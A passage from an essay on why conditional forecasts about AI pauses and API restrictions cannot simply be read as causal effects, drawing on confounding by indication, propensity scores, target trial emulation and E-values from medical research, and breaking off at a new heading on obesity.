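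The shock could also be the disaster itself, because FutureSearch's wording of the question doesn't require the damage to come after the law. If an AI system did two billion dollars of damage in October and Congress passed a pause in November, the condition and the outcome would both be true, even though the pause could not have prevented the damage.

FutureSearch considers the 62 percent a well-reasoned conditional forecast and blames the question for misleading the policymaker. It proposes a different kind of question for people making decisions, but says it has not fixed the pause example.

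### Do restrictions follow alarm?

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The participants gave a 30 percent chance that the US would limit the computing power allowed in training runs by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10 percent chance if one didn't. They reasoned that such a catastrophe would win support for policies previously considered too radical.

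A moderate catastrophe was any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express public concern, so it didn't have to be very large. The participants gave one an 80 percent chance of happening by 2030, compared with 2 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

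In the running example, governments had a 50 percent chance of pausing after an alarm and a 5 percent chance otherwise. We can replace these with the workshop's figures of 30 and 10 percent and keep everything else the same, including the 20 percent chance of an alarm. Learning of a pause then raises the probability of an alarm from 20 to 43 percent, rather than to 71 percent. The evidential risk is 14.6 percent with a pause and 12.3 percent without one. This much weaker link between alarm and policy still makes a pause look harmful, even though the example assumes that a pause removes 40 percent of the risk.

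About 20 professional forecasters and subject-matter experts took part in the workshop, and an average of five or six answered each question. Metaculus reports the median answers and warns readers not to treat them as fully authoritative.

One group at the workshop also wrote a story about how a lasting pause might come about and, like Opus 5, had a shock lead to it. In the story, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries with real and fabricated material. Some victims resign or kill themselves, and one is assassinated. Interpol uncovers the campaign, and the news coverage pushes governments towards a pause.

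Larger groups on the Metaculus website gave similar answers. In one pair of questions, 28 forecasters estimated the chance that somebody would pause the training of a large language model because of a dangerous capability. Their forecast was 3 percent if, before 2025, a model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (the ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help), and 1 percent if none did. In another pair, 52 forecasters put the chance that the US limits computing capacity before 2050 at 30 percent if machines match human intelligence by 2040 and 15 percent if they don't.

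These numbers are evidence of what forecasters believe about governments, which may behave differently. But those beliefs, accurate or not, determine how a conditional forecast should be interpreted. If a forecaster expects pauses to follow alarms, their estimate of the risk given a pause will also reflect the alarm they expect to have preceded it.

The events of 2026 give some evidence about actual behaviour. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. On 8 September, Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI might kill off humanity within a decade (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). By 14 September, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, several AI chief executives had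 "suddenly begun calling for a slowdown" after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned. One of them was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, he did so because of how fast AI capabilities were outrunning safeguards.

The order fits the alarm model, but calling for a slowdown is much easier than imposing one. The July statement also shows that many insiders were worried before the resignation, so the resignation may have been as much a symptom of their concern as a cause of what followed. Someone who heard only that AI executives wanted to slow down would still have had good reason to think people inside the companies had seen something worrying.

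### The workshop's forecasts about API restrictions

In another of the workshop's forecasts, API restrictions appear to help. An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send requests to a language model automatically. In spring 2023, people had begun building "agentized" models such as Auto-GPT, in which a program called a wrapper repeatedly sends requests to a model to work through a long task. The participants worried that such a system might use the model to improve its own wrapper, then use the better wrapper to improve itself further. They put the chance of this kind of recursive self-improvement at 90 percent without API restrictions and 67 percent with them.

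These forecasts are about self-improvement, which is not itself a catastrophe, so they do not estimate catastrophic risk. Metaculus still draws a causal conclusion about policy from them. It writes that raising the chance of such a restriction is "potentially a high impact intervention" for anyone who considers self-improving agents a significant worry.

The participants forecast the outcome "conditional on whether or not" a policy had been implemented. That wording makes the question evidential, though some participants may have answered the interventional question instead. Thinking first about what the restriction does would have been natural, because it acts directly on the process that worried them.

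If alarm were the only confounder, the true effect would be larger than the 23-point difference. Governments would be more likely to restrict APIs in worlds where self-improvement looked imminent, which would raise the 67 percent. Twelve forecasters on Metaculus expected AI systems capable of developing AI software by July 2028 if the US restricted computing power before 2026, and by April 2027 if it didn't. If restrictions are likewise a sign that AI is advancing quickly, these forecasters must think the restrictions themselves would cause a delay of more than 15 months.

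Other policies could bias the API figures in the opposite direction. The participants also considered a ban on open-sourcing powerful language models, which they called an export control. They gave API restrictions a 7 percent chance by 2027 and the two policies together a 5 percent chance, so about five in seven worlds with API restrictions would also have an export control. With both policies in place, they put the chance of self-improvement at 60 percent.

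We can calculate the risk with API restrictions alone from these figures. Out of 100 worlds, seven have API restrictions, and 67 percent of those, or 4.7 worlds, have self-improvement. Three of the 4.7 are among the five worlds with both policies. The other 1.7 are among the two worlds with only API restrictions, so the risk there is about 85 percent, only slightly lower than the 90 percent without API restrictions. On this calculation, most of the apparent benefit of API restrictions depends on the export control that usually comes with them.

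The calculation is rough, because different people may have answered each question and the medians may not be consistent with each other, as one person's beliefs should be. Metaculus gives the same 90 percent for worlds with no API restrictions and for worlds with at most one of the two policies. But the calculation shows how a causal reading can be wrong without any obvious sign of error. A government that restricts APIs probably regulates AI in other ways too, and the 67 percent includes the effects of everything else it does.

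### Warning signs and the value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts useful for decisions, has made some of the most detailed conditional forecasts about AI. *About FRI* lists "conditional policy forecasts to identify the most promising policy solutions" among the institute's work. This aim is causal, since a promising policy is one that would improve the outcome.

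In *Conditional Trees*, one of the institute's studies, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would be good early warnings of human extinction. They defined extinction as a world population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) which events would most change their estimate of the risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

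For comparison, the team took popular questions from forecasting websites, including one on whether the US will limit computing capacity before 2050. Any legal limit on the computing hardware or capacity available to a person, project or company would count, even one passed by a single city.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by their value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate. With U for extinction and c for the event, the formula is

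VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, it is

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

D is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Dividing the total by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen gives a percentage of the maximum.

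Among superforecasters, the question about computing limits scored an average of 0.13 percent of the maximum. The highest score, 6.34 percent, went to a scenario in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat. D is positive whether the estimate goes up or down, so the 0.13 percent doesn't show which way the superforecasters would update. One who thought limits would make AI safer could have had the same score as one who took them as a sign of danger. Opposite updates wouldn't cancel in the average, because the team scored each person before averaging.

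A policy with a low score can still have a large effect. In the running example, learning whether governments pause scores about 1.9 percent of the maximum, and learning whether there is an alarm scores about 20 percent. In the earlier variant where pauses and catastrophes are uncorrelated, learning about the pause scores zero, although imposing one is just as effective. The alarm is much more informative than the pause, but in these examples policymakers can use the pause to lower the risk and can't use the alarm that way.

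The evidential reading is the right one for choosing which events to monitor. Someone monitoring AI in 2030 who learns that an event has happened should consider everything the event implies, including its probable causes. Cutting the arrows into the event, as do() requires, would discard some of that information. McCaslin and colleagues note that the links in their trees can be causal but don't need to be, and they didn't ask the interviewees which links were causal.

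The clearest case is their question about whether there will still be no "aligned AGI" by 2070, meaning no AI system with broad abilities that passes the best available tests of whether it pursues the goals people intend. If somebody sabotaged AI safety research, the risk of extinction would presumably rise. But the superforecasters lowered their estimates of that risk to 0.8 times the original level, on average, when they conditioned on there being no aligned AGI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have inferred that there was probably no AGI of any kind. The experts, who started with much higher estimates, raised theirs to 1.5 times the original level.

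The scores are uncertain. Only seven superforecasters rated the question about computing limits, and their average estimate of the extinction risk was about 0.25%. Forecasters often started by giving a higher probability to an event and extinction happening together than to extinction alone, which is incoherent. The survey prompted them to revise these answers, but McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate.

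The study also describes a later stage of research, separate from the search for warning signs, in which experts predict which policies would reduce the risk most. It calls these predictions "risk mitigation forecasts". A reader who wants to know what limits on computing power would achieve needs a forecast of this kind.

### Slow and rapid progress in the institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked the panel for the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, conditional on the speed of AI progress up to 2030, which a pause might change. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and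 in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

The median expert's estimates were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says the scenarios allow it to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". Rapid progress causes the whole difference in risk between the scenarios only if the causes of that progress don't affect the risk in any other way.

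Technical difficulty probably affects AI progress both before and after 2030. If human-level AI is harder to build than companies expect, progress up to 2030 will be slow, and it may well stay slow for decades. An expert who assumes slow progress up to 2030 can infer that AI will be less capable for much of the century. This inference could explain much of the gap between the two scenarios in the table. Their probabilities differ by less than one percentage point in 2030, when the scenario descriptions end, but by eight points in 2100. About seven of those eight points therefore depend on what experts think will happen after 2030.

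Some of that later difference could still be an effect of early progress. For example, systems that match the best researchers in 2030 could speed up all later research. But a government that held AI to the slow scenario until 2030 would not make the technology harder to build. Once the restriction ended, companies might catch up quickly, and the risk by 2100 could be well above 2 percent.

Government reactions to AI accidents would bias the comparison the other way. In some of the worlds with slow progress, a frightening accident led governments to stop development, and AI in those worlds is more dangerous than one would expect from the slow progress. The size of this bias depends on how likely the experts thought such a pause was, compared with ordinary technical obstacles.

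The experts' written reasons support a partly causal reading. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt, so they evidently thought that speed itself caused at least some of the difference in risk.

If rapid progress were mainly a sign of something like poor international cooperation, experts should also expect more catastrophes unrelated to AI in the rapid scenario. The panel's other answers allow a rough check of this. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed roughly 30 percent of all catastrophic risk to AI. With AI risk at 2 percent, that implies a total of just under 7 percent, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes.

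The similar figures are weak evidence against a confounder that makes the world more dangerous in general. The evidence is weak because medians of different answers don't combine exactly, and because rapid AI progress might prevent some other catastrophes while its causes make them more likely. The figures don't show whether technical difficulty is a confounder, since it would change the risk from AI but not other risks.

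An expert who gives 10 percent has also already allowed for some new policies, so the risk if governments did nothing could be higher. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived.

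Partial identification is a statistical method that narrows an unknown effect to a range of values. The institute's summary gives a fivefold difference but no such range. The experts' reasons make it reasonable to think that part of the difference is an effect of speed, but we can't tell from the forecasts how large that part is.

### What a causal reading would require

The figures for worlds without a new policy need the fewest assumptions. Opus 5's rationale gives a pause only a 1.5 percent chance, so preventing one would leave 98.5 percent of worlds unchanged. Even if preventing a pause made disaster certain in the remaining 1.5 percent, the total risk would rise only to 9.4 percent. The method used earlier to set limits on the effect of a pause when the confounder was missing also works for the workshop's API figures.

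| Forecast | Evidential risk | Chance of condition | Possible interventional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billion-dollar disaster, no US pause | 8% | 98.5% | 7.9–9.4% |
| Billion-dollar disaster, US pause | 62% | 1.5% | 0.9–99.4% |
| Self-improvement, no API restrictions | 90% | 93% | 83.7–90.7% |
| Self-improvement, API restrictions | 67% | 7% | 4.7–97.7% |

A policymaker who trusts the forecaster could therefore use the 8 percent to estimate the risk if Congress is kept from passing a pause, but the 62 percent is almost useless for estimating the risk if a pause is imposed. This asymmetry will appear whenever a policy is unlikely, which is when people most need to argue for it.

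We can read the 62 percent causally only if we assume that whatever leads Congress to act has no separate influence on the damage, and the model's own rationale contradicts that. If the forecast had also included the probability of a shock, and the risk under a pause with and without one, the back-door formula would give an interventional figure, provided the shock was the only important confounder.

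The 67 percent figure is easier to defend. We would have to assume that governments don't restrict APIs in response to signs of self-improvement, or that any resulting bias is small. We would also have to treat the restriction as part of a package with the export control and whatever else usually accompanies it. The workshop's figures would then estimate the effect of the package, which might be what a legislator is voting on.

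For the expert panel's 2 and 10 percent, the assumption is that slowing AI through policy has the same consequences as AI proving hard to build. This is more plausible for the risk by 2030 than by 2100, because a restriction that lasts until 2030 would keep AI at the slower level for the whole shorter period.

The published comparison closest to the interventional reading is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk under business as usual and again in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they gave AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons a 21 percent chance of causing what the study calls catastrophic harm under business as usual, and the concentration of power an 18 percent chance. They expected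 mitigations to make the harms less severe, but still gave both risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm.

The survey supplied the mitigations as part of a scenario, so the experts had less reason to ask what disaster had persuaded governments to adopt them. Reading the comparison causally still requires assuming that the experts considered the technology equally dangerous in both scenarios. An expert who thought that only a frightened government would adopt the mitigations might have imagined a more dangerous world when judging the scenario that included them.

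## How does medicine separate a treatment's effect from the reasons for giving it?

Doctors often prescribe insulin in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. Comparing patients on insulin with other diabetics might therefore make insulin appear to cause heart attacks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* uses this example to explain *confounding by indication*, the bias that arises when the reason for giving a treatment is also a reason to expect a bad outcome. When that reason is the severity of the disease, epidemiologists also call the bias confounding by severity.

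The running example has the same structure. The patient corresponds to the world, the disease to the technology's underlying danger, the symptoms to an alarm, the prescription to a pause, and death to catastrophe. Governments have to judge the danger from alarms, as doctors judge a disease from its symptoms.

In *Lesson 4*, a set of lecture slides on studying drugs in large populations, Stürmer (2019) attributes this bias to good prescribing. As doctors get better at identifying the patients who need a drug, the drug looks worse compared with no treatment. Similarly, if governments in the running example paused only when there was an alarm, the evidential risk given a pause would rise from 22.3 to 30 percent, even though the pause would work as well as before.

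Stürmer also separates a drug's intended effects from its unintended ones. Severe asthma leads to both inhaler prescriptions and asthma deaths, which makes it hard to study whether an inhaler prevents those deaths. It may be easier to study whether the inhaler disturbs the heart's rhythm, since that isn't why doctors prescribe it, although Stürmer warns that the risk factors often overlap. Preventing catastrophe is the intended effect of a pause, so forecasters face the harder problem. A forecast of a pause's economic cost might be less affected by this bias, but a serious AI accident could damage the economy too.

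### Fenoterol and asthma deaths in New Zealand

An epidemic of asthma deaths began in New Zealand in 1976, when fenoterol, an inhaled drug that opens the airways, went on sale there. In 1989, researchers in Wellington published a case-control study, which compared the earlier treatment of people who had died with that of similar people who hadn't. They estimated that a fenoterol prescription multiplied the risk of death by 1.55.

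EpiMonitor's *Asthma Drug Controversy Climaxes With Government Decision to Restrict Use* (1990) describes the dispute that followed. The manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, commissioned reviewers who thought other explanations more plausible. An obvious one was that doctors might have been giving fenoterol to the patients with the worst asthma. Critics also objected that the researchers had taken the drug records of the dead and of the survivors from different sources. The Wellington group ran a second study using a single source for both, with 57 deaths and 227 controls, and the relative risk was 1.99.

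If severity explained the whole association, the relative risk should shrink towards 1 among patients whose asthma is equally severe. Instead, among the patients with the most severe asthma, it rose to as high as 13 in the first study and 9.82 in the second, though these groups were too small to give precise figures.

Forecasters can apply this test to a pause because it requires only their beliefs about each level of alarm, not a record of past pauses. In the running example, the overall risk given a pause is 2.2 times the risk given no pause, but at either level of alarm it is only 0.6 times. A forecaster who thought pauses themselves increased the risk would also give ratios above 1 at a fixed level of alarm.

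The levels have to be narrow enough that the cases within each one are similar. "A serious AI accident" could mean a hundred deaths or a hundred thousand, and governments are more likely to pause after the larger one. A forecaster who compares pausing with not pausing "after a serious accident" may therefore still be comparing worse accidents with milder ones.

Another remedy is to compare the treatment with a second one that doctors give for the same reason, which pharmacologists call an *active comparator*. Everyone compared was ill enough to be prescribed something, so the two groups should be more alike than users and non-users are. For fenoterol, the comparator could be another inhaler of the same type. If patients on both drugs died unusually often, both drugs could be dangerous, or heavy users of either one could be sicker than their prescription records show. To check for differences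 in severity that such records miss, *Is the association between inhaled beta-agonist use and life-threatening asthma* collected clinical details on 129 asthma patients who had died or nearly died and on 655 controls.

For a pause, the comparator could be another policy that a frightened government might adopt, such as compulsory safety testing. Comparing the risk after a pause with the risk after a testing law is better than comparing it with the risk under no new policy, because either law would suggest that something alarming had happened. But governments might reserve a pause for the worst alarms, just as doctors may have reserved fenoterol for the worst asthma. This comparison also doesn't show whether either policy is better than doing nothing.

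In December 1989, the New Zealand government announced that it would restrict fenoterol from the following August. Such a restriction is closer to an intervention than anything in the case-control studies, because it changes what doctors prescribe without changing how many people have severe asthma. Pearce, Beasley and colleagues (1995), in *End of the New Zealand asthma mortality epidemic*, judged the timing of the epidemic consistent with fenoterol as its main cause. Asthma care may have improved in other ways over the same years, so timing alone can't establish that fenoterol was the main cause. In his slides, Stürmer considers whether confounding by indication could explain the pattern and answers, "Maybe, but not entirely!" *A Case-control Study of Asthma Death and Life-threatening Attack*, a later investigation in Japan, reports that opinion stayed divided for years.

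### Right heart catheterisation

A right heart catheter is a thin tube that doctors pass through a vein and the right side of the heart into the artery leading to the lungs. It measures pressure and blood flow, which helps them choose a treatment. The modern version dates from 1970, and by the 1990s US hospitals were using about a million a year with almost no evidence from trials.

*The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care* (Connors, Speroff and colleagues, 1996) studied 5,735 critically ill patients at five US teaching hospitals, 2,184 of whom had a catheter. The researchers expected doctors to use catheters on sicker patients, so they adjusted for this with a *propensity score*, which is a patient's probability of getting the treatment given what the researchers know about the patient before treatment.

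A panel of seven specialists helped choose the variables, which ranged from heart rate and blood tests to income and whether the patient had asked not to be resuscitated. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each patient's probability of getting a catheter in the first 24 hours from these variables. They then paired patients who had a catheter with patients who had a similar probability but no catheter, and compared deaths within 30 days. Among patients with the same true probability, these variables no longer help to predict who got a catheter, so they can't confound the comparison.

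The catheter still looked dangerous after matching. The odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) were 1.24 times as high for patients who got it as for those who didn't, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.49. *High Resolution Treatment Effects Estimation* reports that several later teams confirmed the result on the same data with other methods. But all these methods can adjust only for what the hospitals recorded, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias they all share, such as one from a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient was getting worse.

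Randomisation removes the influence of such impressions. When chance decides who gets a catheter, no feature of the patient, recorded or not, affects the choice. In the causal graph, this deletes every arrow into the treatment, as do() requires. Chance can still leave one group sicker than the other, but this becomes less likely as the trial grows.

*Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005) reports a trial of 1,041 patients in 65 British intensive care units. Of the patients with a catheter, 68 percent died in hospital, compared with 66 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one in the 1996 study. *Pulmonary artery catheters for adult patients in intensive care* (Rajaram, Desai and colleagues, 2013) combined 13 trials with 5,686 patients in total. About 297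 in every 1,000 control patients died, and the pooled estimate for catheter patients was 301. The 1996 study's odds ratio of 1.24 would have meant about 344 deaths per 1,000, which is above the pooled estimate's confidence interval, whose upper end is about 321.

Confounding probably explains much of the discrepancy, because doctors can see things at the bedside that never reach the medical record. It may not explain all of it, since the trials had different patients and took place at different times.

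No one can randomise a pause across many worlds, and this is the largest gap between medicine and forecasting. Nor would a large sample make up for it. The 1996 study had more than five times as many patients as the British trial, but a larger study with the same missing variables would only have estimated the same biased figure more precisely. (Decision-makers could still let chance settle a single decision, an idea that matters more for betting markets.)

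Adjustment also works with the forecaster's beliefs in place of hospital records. In the running example, the propensity score is the chance of a pause, which is 50 percent with an alarm and 5 percent without. Instead of matching, we can weight each world with a pause by one divided by its score. The 1,000 worlds with an alarm and a pause then count double, as 2,000, and the 400 with a pause and no alarm count 20 times, as 8,000. The weighted number of catastrophes is 300 × 2 + 12 × 20 = 840 out of 10,000, or 8.4 percent, which matches the result from the back-door formula.

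Forecasters also have one advantage over the statisticians. A statistician can't adjust for something that no hospital recorded, but a forecaster who suspects that ministers have secret briefings can estimate how likely the briefings are to be alarming and include that in the calculation. The estimate may be poor, though, and a forecaster who doesn't think of the briefings can't adjust for them.

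### Hormone therapy and healthy users

Women who took hormones after menopause once seemed much better protected against heart disease than women who didn't. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis of pooled observational studies that found a relative risk of 0.66 for the combination of oestrogen and progestin. By then hormones were the most commonly prescribed drugs in the United States.

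*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports the Women's Health Initiative's randomised trial of the combination in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. Those who took the hormones had 1.29 times the rate of coronary heart disease of those who took a placebo (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). The organisers stopped this part of the trial early.

One explanation is *healthy-user bias*. According to *Getting It Right*, women who chose hormones were generally leaner and better educated than other women, smoked less, exercised more, and were more likely to seek medical care. Any of these differences could lower the risk of heart disease on its own. The example in which competent governments are more likely to pause has the same causal graph, with good government in place of good health.

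Stürmer shows how strong this bias can be. In a combined analysis of 21 trials, patients who took their medicine reliably had 45 percent lower odds of dying than patients who didn't. Among patients on a placebo, the reduction was 44 percent. The placebo can hardly have caused that reduction, so people who follow instructions must differ from other people in ways that help them survive.

A forecast conditional on "a two-year pause" may have the same flaw. If the condition counts only pauses that last two years, it leaves out worlds where a pause collapsed after three months because countries stopped trusting one another. The remaining worlds have unusually good international cooperation, which could lower the risk with or without a pause. A government deciding whether to start a pause also needs to count the pauses that collapse early.

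Trials analyse patients according to the treatment that chance assigned them, even if they later stop taking it. This *intention-to-treat* analysis estimates the effect of starting a treatment, taking into account that some people may stop.

Many of the hormone studies also compared women who were already taking hormones with women who weren't. In the randomised trials, the extra heart attacks came mainly in the first years of use, so a study that began with established users started after the most dangerous period, as the commentary *Point* explains. When researchers grouped the women in the Initiative's own observational study by how long they had been taking hormones, the results for heart disease agreed with the trial's. Healthy habits therefore only partly explained the contradiction.

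*Target trial emulation* is a way to avoid such mistakes. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow its plan as closely as possible when analysing observational data. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, did this for hormone therapy with observational data from the Nurses' Health Study. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* recommends including only people who have not recently used the treatment, so that follow-up starts when they begin it.

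We can write the same kind of plan for a pause, even though nobody will run the trial:

1. **Eligibility.** The trial covers every world that is possible on 1 January 2027, given what the forecaster knows, and in which no billion-dollar AI disaster has yet happened.
2. **Treatments.** Governments begin a two-year halt on that date in one group of worlds and don't in the other.
3. **Assignment.** Chance decides which group a world joins, so the halt is no evidence of danger.
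4. **Outcome.** Only disasters after 1 January count.
5. **Analysis.** Worlds where the halt collapses stay in the group that began it.

The fourth line would have fixed the timing problem in the FutureSearch question, where the damage could come before the law. Even with the plan, researchers using hospital data still need to adjust for the reasons behind each prescription, and a forecaster still has to estimate the risk in worlds where a halt begins by chance.

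Even a sound trial measures a treatment's effect only under the conditions it tested. Most women in the Initiative started hormones long after menopause, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, notes that women who start earlier may face different risks. Similarly, a pause in AI development might do more good at one stage than at another.

### Accidents that affect the treatment

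Researchers who can't randomise a treatment sometimes look for an accidental factor that influences who gets it, called an *instrumental variable*. The factor has to change the chance of treatment, share no common cause with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the treatment.

Inherited genes can meet these conditions. Doctors prescribe statins to people at risk of heart disease, so simply comparing people who take statins with people who don't can make the drugs look harmful. *Mendelian randomization* describes how researchers instead compare people with different versions of a gene called HMGCR, using the gene's effects as a proxy for a statin's. People have their version of the gene from conception, so a later diagnosis of heart disease can't affect which version they have.

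For a pause, the accident might be a legislator falling ill and missing a close vote. Suppose that such an accident raises the chance of a pause by 10 percentage points in the running example, whether or not there is an alarm. The overall risk of catastrophe then falls by 0.56 percentage points. Dividing 0.56 by 0.1 gives 5.6 points, the difference between the risk if a pause is prevented (14 percent) and the risk if one is imposed (8.4 percent).

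This works much less well for real forecasts. Few people could say whether a missed vote should move their estimate from 11.9 to 11.4 percent, and a small error in either number would greatly change the result. The accident also reveals a pause's effect only in worlds where the accident changes whether a pause happens. Suppose that votes on a pause are close only after an alarm, so the accident raises the chance of a pause by 50 points after an alarm and not at all otherwise. The overall chance of a pause again rises by 10 points, but the risk falls by 2 points, and dividing the fall in risk by the rise in the chance of a pause gives an effect of 20 points. This is the effect after an alarm, which is much larger than the average effect across all worlds.

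The idea is still useful for wording a question. A forecaster who imagines that a pause passed because of one missed vote has less reason to treat the pause as a sign of danger, though something must already have made the vote close.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When researchers can't rule out a hidden confounder, they can work out how strong it would have to be to explain their result. In 2017, the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple measure of that strength, called the *E-value*.

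Suppose that a treatment has no effect, but that a confounder is *a* times as common among treated people as among untreated people and multiplies the risk of a bad outcome by *b*. The apparent harm is greatest when every treated person has the confounder. Their risk is then *b* times the baseline. A fraction 1/*a* of the untreated people have it too, so their average risk is 1 + (*b* − 1)/*a* times the baseline. Dividing the first by the second gives the largest risk ratio that the confounder can produce:

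B = ab / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the strength at which a confounder with *a* equal to *b* could just produce the observed risk ratio R. Setting B equal to R and solving gives

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

The formula is for ratios above 1. For a treatment that seems protective, we first replace R with 1/R.

In the catheter study, the odds ratio of 1.24 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.16 if 30 percent of patients without a catheter die, which gives an E-value of about 1.6. A hidden factor that was 1.6 times as common among catheter patients and raised the risk of death by 60 percent could therefore account for the whole association. A doctor's impression of how the patient was doing could plausibly be linked that strongly to both catheter use and death.

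Connors and colleagues' own sensitivity analysis was much more reassuring than the E-value. They calculated that a missing variable would have to multiply both the risk of death and the risk of catheterisation by six to make a beneficial catheter look harmful. Less confounding would be needed to make a useless catheter look harmful. The E-value is also lower because it assumes the most misleading possible distribution of the confounder. Readers who took the sixfold figure as a general guarantee against confounding would have trusted the study too much.

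This method also works very well for forecasts, because a forecaster can estimate both how much more common alarms are in worlds with a pause (*a*) and how much an alarm multiplies the risk (*b*).

| | Risk ratio (pause / no pause) | E-value | How much more common the alarm or shock is with a pause (*a*) | How much it multiplies the risk (*b*) | Largest ratio it could produce (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
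| Running example | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Billion-dollar disaster, FutureSearch | 7.8 | 15 | 153 | 12 | 11 |

The second row takes its risk ratio from the forecast of 62 and 8 percent, and its last three columns from the invented shock used earlier to explain that forecast. The shock multiplies the risk by only 12, which is less than the E-value of 15, but it can still explain the forecast because it is so much more common in worlds with a pause. A confounder can therefore fall below the E-value on one of the two measures, but it must exceed the risk ratio on both. Anyone who thinks a shock would multiply the risk by less than about 7.8 therefore can't explain the whole forecast by the shock alone.

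A low E-value doesn't show that a policy has no effect. In the variant of the running example where pauses and catastrophes are uncorrelated, the risk ratio and the E-value are both 1, although the pause is just as effective as in the original example.

### When nobody pauses without an alarm

Every form of adjustment requires both treated and untreated cases at each level of the confounder. Statisticians call this condition *overlap*, or *positivity*, because every kind of patient must have an above-zero chance of receiving each treatment.

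If doctors always treat a certain kind of patient, no amount of hospital data can show what happens to such patients without treatment. Doctors who are too sure that a treatment is needed can also keep patients out of randomised trials. *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients* reports the first randomised trial of the right heart catheter. Of 148 potentially eligible patients, the researchers randomised only 33. They had to exclude 52 otherwise eligible patients because the attending physician felt ethically bound to use a catheter.

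Suppose that governments in the running example never pause without an alarm. The back-door formula needs the risk given a pause and no alarm, but that probability is undefined (zero divided by zero) because no such worlds exist. Worlds with an alarm and an imposed pause still contribute 6 percentage points to the interventional risk. The 80 percent of worlds without an alarm could contribute anything from 0 to 80 points, so the interventional risk is between 6 and 86 percent.

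Medical researchers who face this problem can restrict the question to patients whom doctors might or might not have treated. For a pause, that means asking only about worlds with an alarm, where the risk is 50 percent without a pause and 30 percent with one. A government that has just seen an alarm needs this comparison. It doesn't help people who want a pause before any alarm, unless they also assume something about how pauses work. A forecaster who believes that a pause removes 40 percent of the risk in any circumstances can estimate a 3 percent risk for worlds with a pause and no alarm, but that figure comes entirely from the belief.

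Near-failures of overlap are more common and harder to notice. In the invented model of the FutureSearch forecast, only 100 of the 98,000 worlds without a shock have a pause. To calculate the risk if every world had a pause, we have to use those 100 worlds to represent all 98,000. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what the forecaster believes about a pause without a shock, which they consider extremely unlikely.

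The forecaster also has to imagine why Congress would pass a pause when nothing alarming had happened. Perhaps voters have turned against AI companies over lost jobs, or the United States and China have signed a wider agreement. Each reason could affect the risk of catastrophe differently and would probably lead to a different kind of pause. Holding alarm fixed removes one confounder, but the rarer a pause is at that level of alarm, the more the answer depends on the reason the forecaster imagines for it.

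## Which pause does do(pause) describe?

A pause that Congress enacted because of job losses might bind only American companies and lapse after an election, while one that the United States negotiated with China might cover both countries and last for years. A forecaster who gives a single figure for P(catastrophe | do(pause)) has to choose one of these pauses or average over several. Two forecasters who choose differently can give very different figures even if they agree about everything else.

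### The effect of obesity

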